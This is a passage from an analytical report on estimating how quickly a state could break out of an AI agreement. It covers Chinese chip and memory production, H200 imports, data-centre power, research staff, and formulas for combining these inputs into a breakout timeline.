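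Huawei looks stronger by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, than by arithmetic. Measured by bandwidth, its output of chips with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to only 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is a useful measure for a state that wants to run a stolen model, but arithmetic is a better guide to a large training run.

Huawei could make more chips if it had more memory. If it smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese makers devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e. That is more than ten times its 2028 output without the smuggled HBM, so a breakout estimate for the early 2030s shouldn't simply extend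 the 1% figure.

### Disagreement about China's pace

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's output before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department put China's production for that year at 200,000 AI chips. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, used a median estimate of 400,000 and also tested 800,000, under what he called very aggressive assumptions. Epoch AI later estimated that the 2025 figure was 800,000. This doesn't overturn McGuire's argument, because at that level Huawei would still have had only about 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027 if it made four million chips that year.

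Huawei has since moved up the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* gives the launch date as the first quarter of 2027. Huawei says the chip will have twice the performance of its predecessor. However, an earlier launch doesn't increase the supply of memory, and Huawei admits it can't meet demand. Even if the new chip doubled Huawei's output from the same amount of HBM, the company's share would rise only from about 1% to 2%.

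A memory breakthrough would do more. World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠* reports that Huawei will present an HBM design in February 2027 with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. The design bonds whole wafers together, which requires very precise alignment. A research paper is not evidence that a factory can make it in volume. 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」* reports that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. That forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's, since the Chinese share of the home market can rise simply because Beijing keeps Nvidia out.

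Other evidence suggests that Epoch AI's projection is too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), published in late November, reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's most advanced stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and nobody has confirmed any output from XMC's HBM line. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Huawei's total would fall by about 120,000 H100e, or 14%. The effect on later years would be larger, because the 2028 projection depends entirely on Chinese HBM.

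The two accounts also differ on the 950PR's memory. Tom's Hardware describes it as HBM designed by Huawei and made by an undisclosed company, while Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that it is closer to phone memory. The difference matters for breakout because, if 750,000 chips carry HBM, a Chinese supplier is already making far more of it than outsiders have counted.

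### Legal imports and the H200

Imports can change faster than factory output because a government can allow or stop them with a single decision. The chip at issue in 2026 was Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100 and has more memory. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and a January 2026 rule set the conditions (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it sold for use in the United States, and each shipment had to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25% tariff. McGuire calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029.

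Beijing let in very few H200 chips. The first deliveries came in August. That month, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each approved company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese officials want companies to use domestic chips where they can, especially for running finished models.

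Nvidia ended the trade on 17 November. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* reported that she later told CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 to anyone. A new political agreement might therefore not bring the sales back.

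At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. Stan (2026) notes in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that in August Nvidia was still forecasting no data centre revenue from China. Most of the Hong Kong chips therefore seem to be missing from Nvidia's reported sales. The figure of 600,000 comes from two anonymous sources, and it is unclear who owns the chips.

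If the figure is right, an estimate of China's breakout time should count those chips separately. They equal about 600,000 H100e, nearly a third of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025, and they are already on territory that Beijing controls. Beijing's own import policy is the obstacle, and Beijing could drop it on the day it left an agreement. Companies would still need weeks or months to install the chips, and any that Nvidia still holds might leave Hong Kong first. An analyst could, for example, assume that half of the chips become available within three months, then repeat the estimate with none of them and with all of them.

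Large orders of weaker chips can also add significant computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow Nvidia to sell to China. If each had a tenth of an H100's computing power (an assumption for illustration), three million would add 300,000 H100e.

### Four sources of supply

A forecast from early 2026 estimated how many chips China could get that year from legal imports, domestic production, smuggling, and foreign factories making chips for Chinese companies in breach of the controls. The total was equivalent to 320,000 B300 chips, or about 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% range of 510,000 to 2 million H100e. The table compares each source's share of that total with later evidence.

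| Source | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of H200s | 650,000 (60%) | Perhaps 100,000 in the mainland, and about 600,000 held in Hong Kong |
| Huawei's domestic production | 270,000 (25%) | 880,000, including chips with foreign parts |
| Smuggled chips and illegal foreign fabrication | 160,000 (15%) | 480,000 smuggled in 2025, with no figure for 2026 |

Imports fell far short of the forecast and Huawei did much better, so the total may come out close even though the forecasts for its two largest parts were wrong. The errors were probably connected, because when Beijing keeps American chips out, Chinese companies have to buy Huawei's, and Huawei has more reason to find memory wherever it can. An analyst who varies each source independently would miss this connection and might get too wide a range for the total.

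Illegal foreign fabrication has been an important source of Chinese AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, made nearly three million logic dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. At two dies a chip and a 70% packaging yield, three million dies would be enough for about a million 910Cs. Some of the chips that analysts count as Chinese production therefore contain TSMC dies, a source that may now be closed. The 950 probably relies much more on SMIC, which could explain its smaller dies.

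### If an agreement halts production

Under an agreement that stopped factories making AI chips, breakout capacity would depend on how quickly they could restart. Assuming Epoch AI's five-month lag, a state that restarted from empty production lines would get no finished chips until the lag had passed, and at most seven months' output in the first year. At Huawei's 2026 rate without foreign HBM, seven months' output would be about 290,000 H100e, which would add 15% to China's 2025 stock. Nvidia's suppliers would make about 13 million H100e in the same time at their 2026 rate, if the governments of Taiwan and South Korea also let them restart.

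Real factories would probably take longer, because machines need testing and yields usually drop after a long shutdown. The restart would be quicker if the halt covered only AI chips. SMIC has more advanced capacity than Huawei's AI chips require, and CXMT sells most of its memory for phones and computers. If those products were still allowed, workers would stay in practice and most of the machines would keep running, so the state would mainly have to switch them to different designs.

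Hidden parts could shorten the wait much more. Someone who has logic dies and HBM stacks in storage needs only to package them. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, just before the US ban took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, subtracts what Huawei's chips had used by the end of 2025, and concludes that the remainder would supply 280,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 220,000 H100e. That is not much less than the seven months of restarted production. Inspectors who visited only the factories would miss these stored parts, so they would also need records of past purchases. Even those records would leave out smuggled memory. Epoch AI inferred the amount smuggled from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls its estimate highly speculative.

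Access to equipment would limit how many chips China could make in a longer breakout. China still buys important machines from abroad, including bonding tools from Austria's EV Group and the Dutch company Besi, and grinding tools from Japan's DISCO. Export controls do not cover many of these purchases, but foreign governments could extend the controls and end servicing if China abandoned an agreement. Machines already in place would keep running until they needed a part that no Chinese company could supply. The most advanced lithography machines would be even harder to replace. A Chinese start-up backed by Huawei has built a prototype of an older type of lithography machine, but analysts think it is years away from matching ASML's production volume. A one-year estimate can therefore mostly ignore servicing, but a five-year estimate should assume that output falls unless domestic toolmakers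 catch up.

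## Estimating electricity supply and research staff

New chips don't help a state's breakout until it has powered buildings to put them in and people who can train a model on them. Chips already in use have electricity, so power hardly matters in a breakout of a few weeks. It becomes important over a year or more, when a state has to supply electricity to a large delivery such as the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

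### From chips to megawatts

A chip's rated power understates what it needs, because the servers, network and cooling around it use electricity too. Epoch AI estimates the total for a site running at full load by multiplying:

site power = number of chips × rated power × server overhead × network overhead × PUE

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors and other parts inside each machine, and network overhead covers the switches between machines. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power divided by the power of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI sets network overhead at 1.14 and PUE at 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others.

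Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the newer B200 at up to 1,000, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs. Server overhead multiplies these figures by 1.82 for H100s and 1.53 for B200s. At a PUE of 1.4, an H100 needs 700 × 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.4 watts, or about 2,030, and a B200 needs about 2,440. But a B200 does about 2.3 times as much work, so 435,000 of them match a million H100s. The table's last row scales up Huawei's data centre at Horinger, where chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s need 170 megawatts for computing.

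| One million H100e, made up of | Computing equipment | Whole site, PUE 1.2 | Whole site, PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s (released 2022) | 1.5 GW | 1.7 GW | 2.0 GW |
| B200s | 0.8 GW | 0.9 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 2.1 GW | 2.5 GW | 2.9 GW |

Other evidence fits these figures. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 GW for computing per million H100e, a little more than the figure in the B200 row. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, or 1.5 GW per million H100e, which is between the figures in the H100 and B200 rows.

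*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of newer chips. A site with enough power for a million H100s could therefore run B200s equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, so a state with access to new chips can nearly double its compute without more power.

### Why national generation is the wrong measure

Two gigawatts is a small amount for a large country. According to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, demand on the main Texas grid has peaked at 85.9 GW, and 42% of the grid's capacity went unused for half of 2024. The difficulty is delivering the power to a particular site. Before a grid operator connects a large new user, it simulates the network at peak demand to see which lines and substations would overload, and the utility then has to build the upgrades. By October 2025, developers had asked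 to connect 143.5 GW of data centres in Texas, far above the grid's record demand. Many of these requests are speculative or duplicates, but operators still have to work through them.

Building new power plants doesn't add supply quickly. Berkeley Lab found that US power projects completed in 2025 took a median of five years after requesting a grid connection (Fortune, 2026). Waits for transformers, which convert grid power to usable voltages, have grown from 24–30 months to four or five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy* from DRI, a New York University research institute.

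*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a US data centre takes about 24 months on average from approval to running chips. A project that still needs approval will therefore probably come too late for a breakout within a year or two. For a breakout that soon, an analyst should count finished buildings with a live power connection, then add sites where the substation is nearly complete.

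Satellite images help with this count because substations and cooling equipment are usually visible. Epoch AI counts the fans on cooling units to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and so how much computing power it can run. It expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. But its list of sites covered only about 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, so a state could have much more powered space than the images show.

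A state that needs power quickly can also generate it on site. When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. That much power would run about 69,000 H100s or 57,000 B200s, and the B200s would have as much computing power as 132,000 H100s. A government could free up more power by ordering factories or households to use less, though nobody has tried this on the scale of a national AI project.

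### American and Chinese power in 2026

US developers are short of powered sites. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and that the utility AEP Ohio has paused new data centre connections. Nvidia's expected shipments for the year, 5.9 million chips, would need at least 14 GW at the B200's power. If the United States received 72% of them, its share of compute since 2022, those chips would need about 10 GW, but only a little over 6 GW of planned capacity is still on schedule. The comparison is rough, since some chips will replace older ones and others will wait for buildings that open in 2027. But it suggests that US data centre space with power may grow more slowly than the US chip supply over one year.

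Analysts disagree about how long this will last. Morgan Stanley estimated a US shortfall of 44 GW between 2025 and 2028, according to The Daily Star. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, because energy costs little compared with chips and companies can pay for it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model supports his point about willingness to pay, because a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt US site $543 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Companies can pay to get turbines sooner, but paying more can't eliminate every wait for transformers and permits.

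China's grid has much more spare capacity than the US grid. David Fishman, a consultant at The Lantau Group, told Fortune (2025) that China's reserve margin, the generating capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80% to 100%, compared with about 15% on US regional grids. In Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, he also called grid connection "a non-issue in China". Both claims are Fishman's, but data centres' share of electricity use also suggests that China has more spare capacity. *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (The Strategist, May 2026) puts data centres at 1.68% of China's electricity use, rising to 3% by 2030. US data centres already used about 4% in 2023, and Quartz (2026) reports a projection of 9% to 17% by 2030.

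China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. These figures cover different categories, and wind and solar rarely reach their rated output. China's best sites for clean power are also mostly far from where people use it (ISI Markets, 2026). The government is responding by moving data centres closer to the power, and Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants them to absorb surplus renewable capacity.

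According to a popular claim, this surplus can make up for less efficient Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives figures for a 400-megawatt site, which could hold either 2,154 Nvidia racks of 72 B200s each or 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, each with 384 Ascend 910Cs. Allowing for how fast memory can feed the processors, the Nvidia site would do nearly twice as much training work.

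To match the American site, China would need about 1,010 Huawei systems and 780 megawatts. At ChinaTalk's electricity prices, three years of power would cost about $680 million, only about $100 million more than at the smaller American site. These power costs support the claim, but the 1,010 systems would contain 388,000 chips, about 90% of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The American site would use less than 3% of Nvidia's shipments for the year.

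China's spare power can therefore make up for the inefficiency of its chips, but not for their shortage. Running all of Huawei's 2026 output would take about 2.6 GW, compared with 0.9 GW for the same computing power in B200s. The extra 1.7 GW is tiny for China's grid. The surplus would become a major advantage only if China had as much computing power as America's 14.4 million H100e, all of it in Huawei chips, which would need about 42 GW.

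The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are the exception. They would need about 1.2 GW, since an H200 has the same power rating as an H100. ChinaTalk reports that many Chinese data centres are idle, partly because they lack advanced chips. Some could house the H200s quickly, although older buildings may lack the cooling that dense AI servers need.

### Which people matter

Running a data center takes few people. ChinaTalk expects Microsoft's 400-megawatt site in Wisconsin to employ about 500, which it considers the upper end for such sites. At that ratio of staff to power, a site with B200s equivalent to a million H100s would need about 1,300 technicians, guards and other staff.

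Training a model also takes hundreds or thousands of engineers and researchers to prepare data, write software and run experiments. Universities train more of them every year, but people who can lead a frontier run are much scarcer. They have taken a run on tens of thousands of chips from start to finish, and can tell whether a bad result comes from faulty hardware, a software error or a poor design. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world can do this, though that is a rough judgement. The group must be small because people can only learn the work at the few companies with clusters that large.

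Breakout estimates represent inexperience as longer preparation, failed runs and lower utilisation. Repeating Grok 4's training run on a million H100e takes 19 days at 30% utilisation, but an inexperienced team that achieved 15% would need 39 days. If that team also had to start over halfway through, it would need 58 days.

### Counting researchers

The most common measure is authorship at leading machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS. The Economist counted the first authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025 by the country where they worked, and the bank MUFG reproduced the results:

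| Country of work | First authors at NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 2,152 |
| United States | 1,810 |
| South Korea | 244 |
| United Kingdom | 230 |
| Germany | 210 |
| Singapore | 157 |
| Canada | 140 |
| Switzerland | 129 |
| France | 103 |
| Australia | 86 |

In May, The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported a similar pattern at another conference, where about 32% of the papers came from the United States and more than half from mainland China and Hong Kong combined.

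Conference counts are a poor measure of who could train a frontier model. They include researchers on many topics irrelevant to large training runs and leave out engineers who don't publish. They also include many students. Nearly half of China's researchers in The Economist's study were still in education, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Anyone can also read a published paper, so its results help every state with the chips to use them, wherever the author works.

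Counting researchers by where they studied gives China a much larger lead. Half of the researchers at NeurIPS 2025 had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the share who started in the United States fell from 20% to 12%. This count measures a country's ability to train researchers, but it includes many who now work for its rivals, so place of work is the better guide to a breakout within a year.

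Data on who works at leading laboratories would be the best measure of research talent. An analyst can collect names from professional profiles and the reports that accompany new models, but these lists mix product staff with researchers and rarely show who ran the training. They also omit people whose employers keep their work secret.

### Where Chinese researchers work

Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at that year's NeurIPS. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. US institutions therefore lost about 2% of the group a year. The sample excludes researchers who arrived after 2019 and graduates who never left China.

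City AM reports that about three-fifths of those graduates continue their studies in China, and that the share who remain there has more than doubled since 2019. Together, the two studies suggest that the United States keeps most of the Chinese researchers it already has but attracts a smaller share of new ones. This would weaken its position more over five or ten years than over one.

A few returnees can still matter a great deal, because one experienced person can save a laboratory months of failed experiments. Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in the United States, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Such a move would barely change a count of thousands of authors.

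### What a breakout would do to mobility

China already has many of the controls needed to keep its experts at home. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. In September, Beijing extended the requirement to some of their spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that new border rules also let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country over illegal activity that threatens national or industrial security.

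Analysts can therefore assume that few of China's leading researchers would leave the country after a breakout began. The same curbs may also reduce the number who return. The Straits Times suggests that engineers with global ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers. A researcher in California also has a strong reason to ignore a recall if returning might mean losing the right to leave again. Beijing can appeal to researchers abroad, but it has little legal power over them.

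The United States depends more on foreign staff, so it could lose more people in a breakout. In the worldwide 2019 sample, 100 of the 675 researchers were of Chinese origin and worked at US institutions. Judging by the Carnegie figures, few would probably leave by choice, but the US government might bar many of them from a secret national project or take months to clear them. Those months would count as preparation time. Any who went to China would reduce America's staff and improve China's starting point by bringing their knowledge.

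### AI systems and published methods as substitutes

AI systems already do part of this work. The AI Futures Project treats METR's time-horizon measurements as the best single piece of evidence on coding automation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project said that time horizons were still growing rapidly. It also pointed to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after release. These sales show that engineers find the tool useful, but they don't measure how many researchers it could replace.

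Suppose a breakout project would take 12 months, eight of them spent on engineering that AI could make three times as fast. With AI, the project would take about 6.7 months. If AI made the engineering ten times as fast, the project would still take 4.8 months, because the four months spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next would not shrink. In such a project, AI reduces the need for ordinary engineers well before it reduces the need for people who can lead a training run.

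The state also has to keep its access to the AI. A US project could use the strongest closed models, while a Chinese one would lose any foreign model as soon as the provider closed its account, and would then have to rely on Chinese or open-weight models. Running thousands of AI engineers also takes chips away from training, which matters most to a state with few chips.

Published methods reduce the need for staff most when a state aims to match an existing model. Its team can start from open weights and a documented recipe, so it needs far fewer people who can invent designs. But recipes leave out much of what engineers learn by running a particular kind of hardware, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips suggests. To pass the frontier, a state would need people or AI systems that can solve problems nobody has written about.

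## Combining the inputs into one estimate

A state's chips, electricity and staff are measured in different units. One way to combine them is to score each input as a fraction of the leader's, so that a state with 40% of the leader's chips scores 0.4. The formula for combining the scores depends on how well an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two states.

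### Four formulas

Suppose State A has 10% of the leader's chips, 60% of its staff and the same amount of power. State B has 40% of each, with enough power to run all its chips.

| | Chips | Staff | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| State B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the formulas below, x1, x2 and x3 are the scores, and w1, w2 and w3 are weights that add up to 1. The simplest is the weighted average:

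score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + w3 × x3

With equal weights, State A scores 0.57 and State B scores 0.40. A gain in one input adds the same amount no matter how low the other scores are, so State A would still score 0.53 with no chips.

The weighted product, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, avoids that result:

score = x1^w1 × x2^w2 × x3^w3

A 1% rise in an input raises the score by about its weight in percent, so if chips have a weight of a third, 1% more chips adds about 0.33% to the score. If any input is zero, the score is zero. State A scores 0.39 and State B scores 0.40, nearly a tie.

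The bottleneck model uses only the lowest score:

score = the smallest of x1, x2 and x3

State A gets 0.1 and State B 0.4. More staff or power wouldn't help State A until it had more chips.

All three are special cases of a general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

score = (w1 × x1^ρ + w2 × x2^ρ + w3 × x3^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to staff, a buyer trying to keep costs down will raise its ratio of chips to staff by σ%. As σ grows without limit the formula becomes the average, at 1 it becomes the product, and at 0 it becomes the minimum. Inputs with σ above 1 are called substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. State B scores 0.40 throughout because its inputs are equal, but State A's score changes greatly:

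| σ | State A's score |
|---|---|
| 0 (bottleneck) | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 |
| 1 (product) | 0.39 |
| 2.6 | 0.51 |
| No limit (average) | 0.57 |

State A overtakes State B when σ passes about 1.05, so the ranking depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

The best direct evidence comes from AI companies' spending. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to compare changes in each company's research compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. In their main version, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

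Their other version measures compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could run. They reason that as frontier models grow, the experiments needed to improve them must grow too. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more of these large experiments. The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

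Neither result is secure. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. It also assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates would not change if the true share was a different constant, but both could be wrong if it varied. The assumption weakens the second version most because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so the data contain little information about how companies trade them against staff. The first version is also sensitive to the measure of compute prices. An alternative measure cuts σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements.

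Later work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson argues that much depends on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones, and the answer also affects which version to use. If they do carry over, a state with few chips can learn a lot from small experiments, and total compute is the better measure.

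However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which better algorithms improved training efficiency 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They suggest that developers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A developer short of chips might look for different methods, which would make the gap less worrying for a state with few chips.

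*TasteVal* (2026) tests whether an AI researcher can get more out of a fixed amount of experiment compute by thinking more. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 got more out of its experiments when it used more computing power to plan and analyse them. Its most intensive setting was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the next most intensive, for 53% more total cost. But the 95% range for that gain is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The result suggests that thinking can partly substitute for experiment compute on test tasks, which is weaker evidence than a frontier project would provide.

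Which version to use in a breakout estimate can depend partly on the state's target. Total compute is a reasonable measure for a state repeating a known recipe, because it can rely on other developers' large experiments. The frontier-experiment version probably fits better if the state is trying to pass the frontier, since it then has to find out for itself what works at that scale.

### Unlimited AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips

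The value of σ matters even more if AI systems can do most research work, because a state could then add researchers much faster than chips. When σ is below 1, extra researchers bring less and less, and research speed approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = compute score × w^(1/ρ), where w is the weight on compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a ρ of −0.2, which is equivalent to a σ of 0.83. With equal weights on compute and researchers, unlimited researchers could then speed up work on the same chips about 32-fold. The ceiling falls to fivefold at a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing that Forethought's note quotes from an Epoch AI post.

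Suppose a state has a tenth of the leader's chips and unlimited AI researchers. Its research speed depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers. It would reach half the leader's current speed if σ were 0.7, but more than three times that speed if σ were 0.83. Existing data can't distinguish between these two values for AI research. The example leaves out the chips needed to run the AI researchers.

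Manufacturing may be a poor guide to σ in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while staff at frontier companies grew two to three times a year from 2023 to 2025. If σ had been well below 1 throughout, companies would have gained little from adding compute so much faster than people, yet they kept doing it. This doesn't rule out the frontier-experiment version, because those experiments grew in size too. Whitfill also accepts that σ may change over time, so a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could run for a while and then die out when σ fell below 1.

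### Setting the weights

Equal weights are hard to defend, though convenient. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, derive the weights from spending, because in a competitive market a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much it contributes. They guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending and use a central value of 67%. The lower figure matches a report, cited by Whitfill, that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024.

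Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who thought that ten times as much compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. In the weighted product, that implies a compute weight of 0.70. This is one person's guess, but it is close to the spending figure.

The square root in Gan's model amounts to a weight of 0.5. The table shows how much the choice matters for a state with the leader's staff but a tenth of its compute, using the weighted product:

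| Weight on compute | Research speed relative to the leader |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32% |
| 0.59 | 26% |
| 0.67 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 18% |

Spending shares are imperfect weights. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a company doesn't choose its inputs perfectly, its spending shares reflect only what it believes the inputs are worth. The shares also reflect choices made at American prices. A state that can't buy chips freely may spend little on them even though it would gain a great deal from more.

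In the two-state example, using more realistic weights matters as much as the choice of formula. If chips get two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, with power left out because it only limits how many chips can run, State A scores 0.27 on the average and 0.18 on the product. State B scores 0.40, so it leads on every formula.

### Choosing a formula

The bottleneck model fits parts that have to work together in fixed proportions, such as the logic dies and HBM in an AI chip, or chips and the electricity to run them. It is also the safest choice for a breakout of a few weeks, because a state has little time to redesign its project around a shortage. Over a longer period the model can badly underestimate what a state can do, as it did when Huawei redesigned its chips to cope with its shortage of HBM.

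Averaging makes sense for inputs that do the same job. For example, Nvidia and Huawei chips can both count toward a state's total H100-equivalents (H100e) if the analyst adjusts for software. Averaging chips with staff or power is much harder to justify, because a state that can't train a model at all can still get a high score.

The weighted product is a reasonable middle case for research over a year or more, where better researchers can choose experiments more carefully but still need compute to run them. METR (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project combines labour and compute in a similar way. The general formula is most useful for testing how much the estimate depends on σ, because nobody has measured σ well enough to justify using a single value.

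An analyst can also use different formulas at different steps. The number of chips that can run is the smaller of the number installed and the number the available power can support. The weighted product then combines those chips with staff to estimate research speed.

### From scores to time

To convert a capacity score into a breakout estimate in months, the analyst lists the tasks and works out which can overlap. The analyst then adds up the times of tasks done in sequence, counting only the slowest task in each group done in parallel.

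Suppose the leader needs 60 days to connect its chips and 90 days to prepare data and software. Different teams do this work at the same time, so preparation takes 90 days. The leader then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP on 2.5 million H100e, the central US pool from the earlier example, which takes 77 days at 30% utilisation. Suppose also that every state needs the same 60 days to connect its chips, but that a state with fewer staff takes proportionately longer to prepare data and software. The times in days are:

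| | Data and software | Training run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 90 | 77 | 167 |
| State B | 225 | 193 | 418 |
| State A | 150 | 772 | 922 |

If engineers could test the software only after the chips were connected, preparation would be sequential and each total would rise by 60 days.

If each stage depends on a single input, adding the stage times together is equivalent to using the general formula with a σ of 0.5 and weights equal to the share of time the leader spends on each stage. On this basis, State A works at 18% of the leader's speed and State B at 40%. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to training methods. If a training run has two necessary parts and AI improves only one, overall progress stalls as the other part comes to take up nearly all of the compute.

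States with the same scores can have very different breakout times, because the score leaves out the target and the starting point. If State A only wanted to match Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, its training run would take 77 days and the whole effort would take 227 days. It would finish more than six months before State B reached the harder target, with a quarter of the chips. A state that already had a partly trained model would also need less time than its score suggests.

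### Finding the binding input

The binding input is the one whose increase would shorten breakout time most. To find it, an analyst changes one input at a time and recalculates the total. Doubling inputs in the example gives these breakout times in days:

| Change | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 922 | 418 |
| Twice the chips | 536 | 418 |
| Twice the power | 922 | 418 |
| Twice the staff | 847 | 305 |
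| Twice the chips and power | 536 | 321 |

State A's binding input is chips, as its low chip score suggests. Chips and power limit State B equally, so adding only one of them saves no time, but doubling both would save 97 days. Testing one input at a time can miss a pair like this, and it makes staff appear to be State B's binding input. The analyst should therefore also test inputs that have to match by changing them together.

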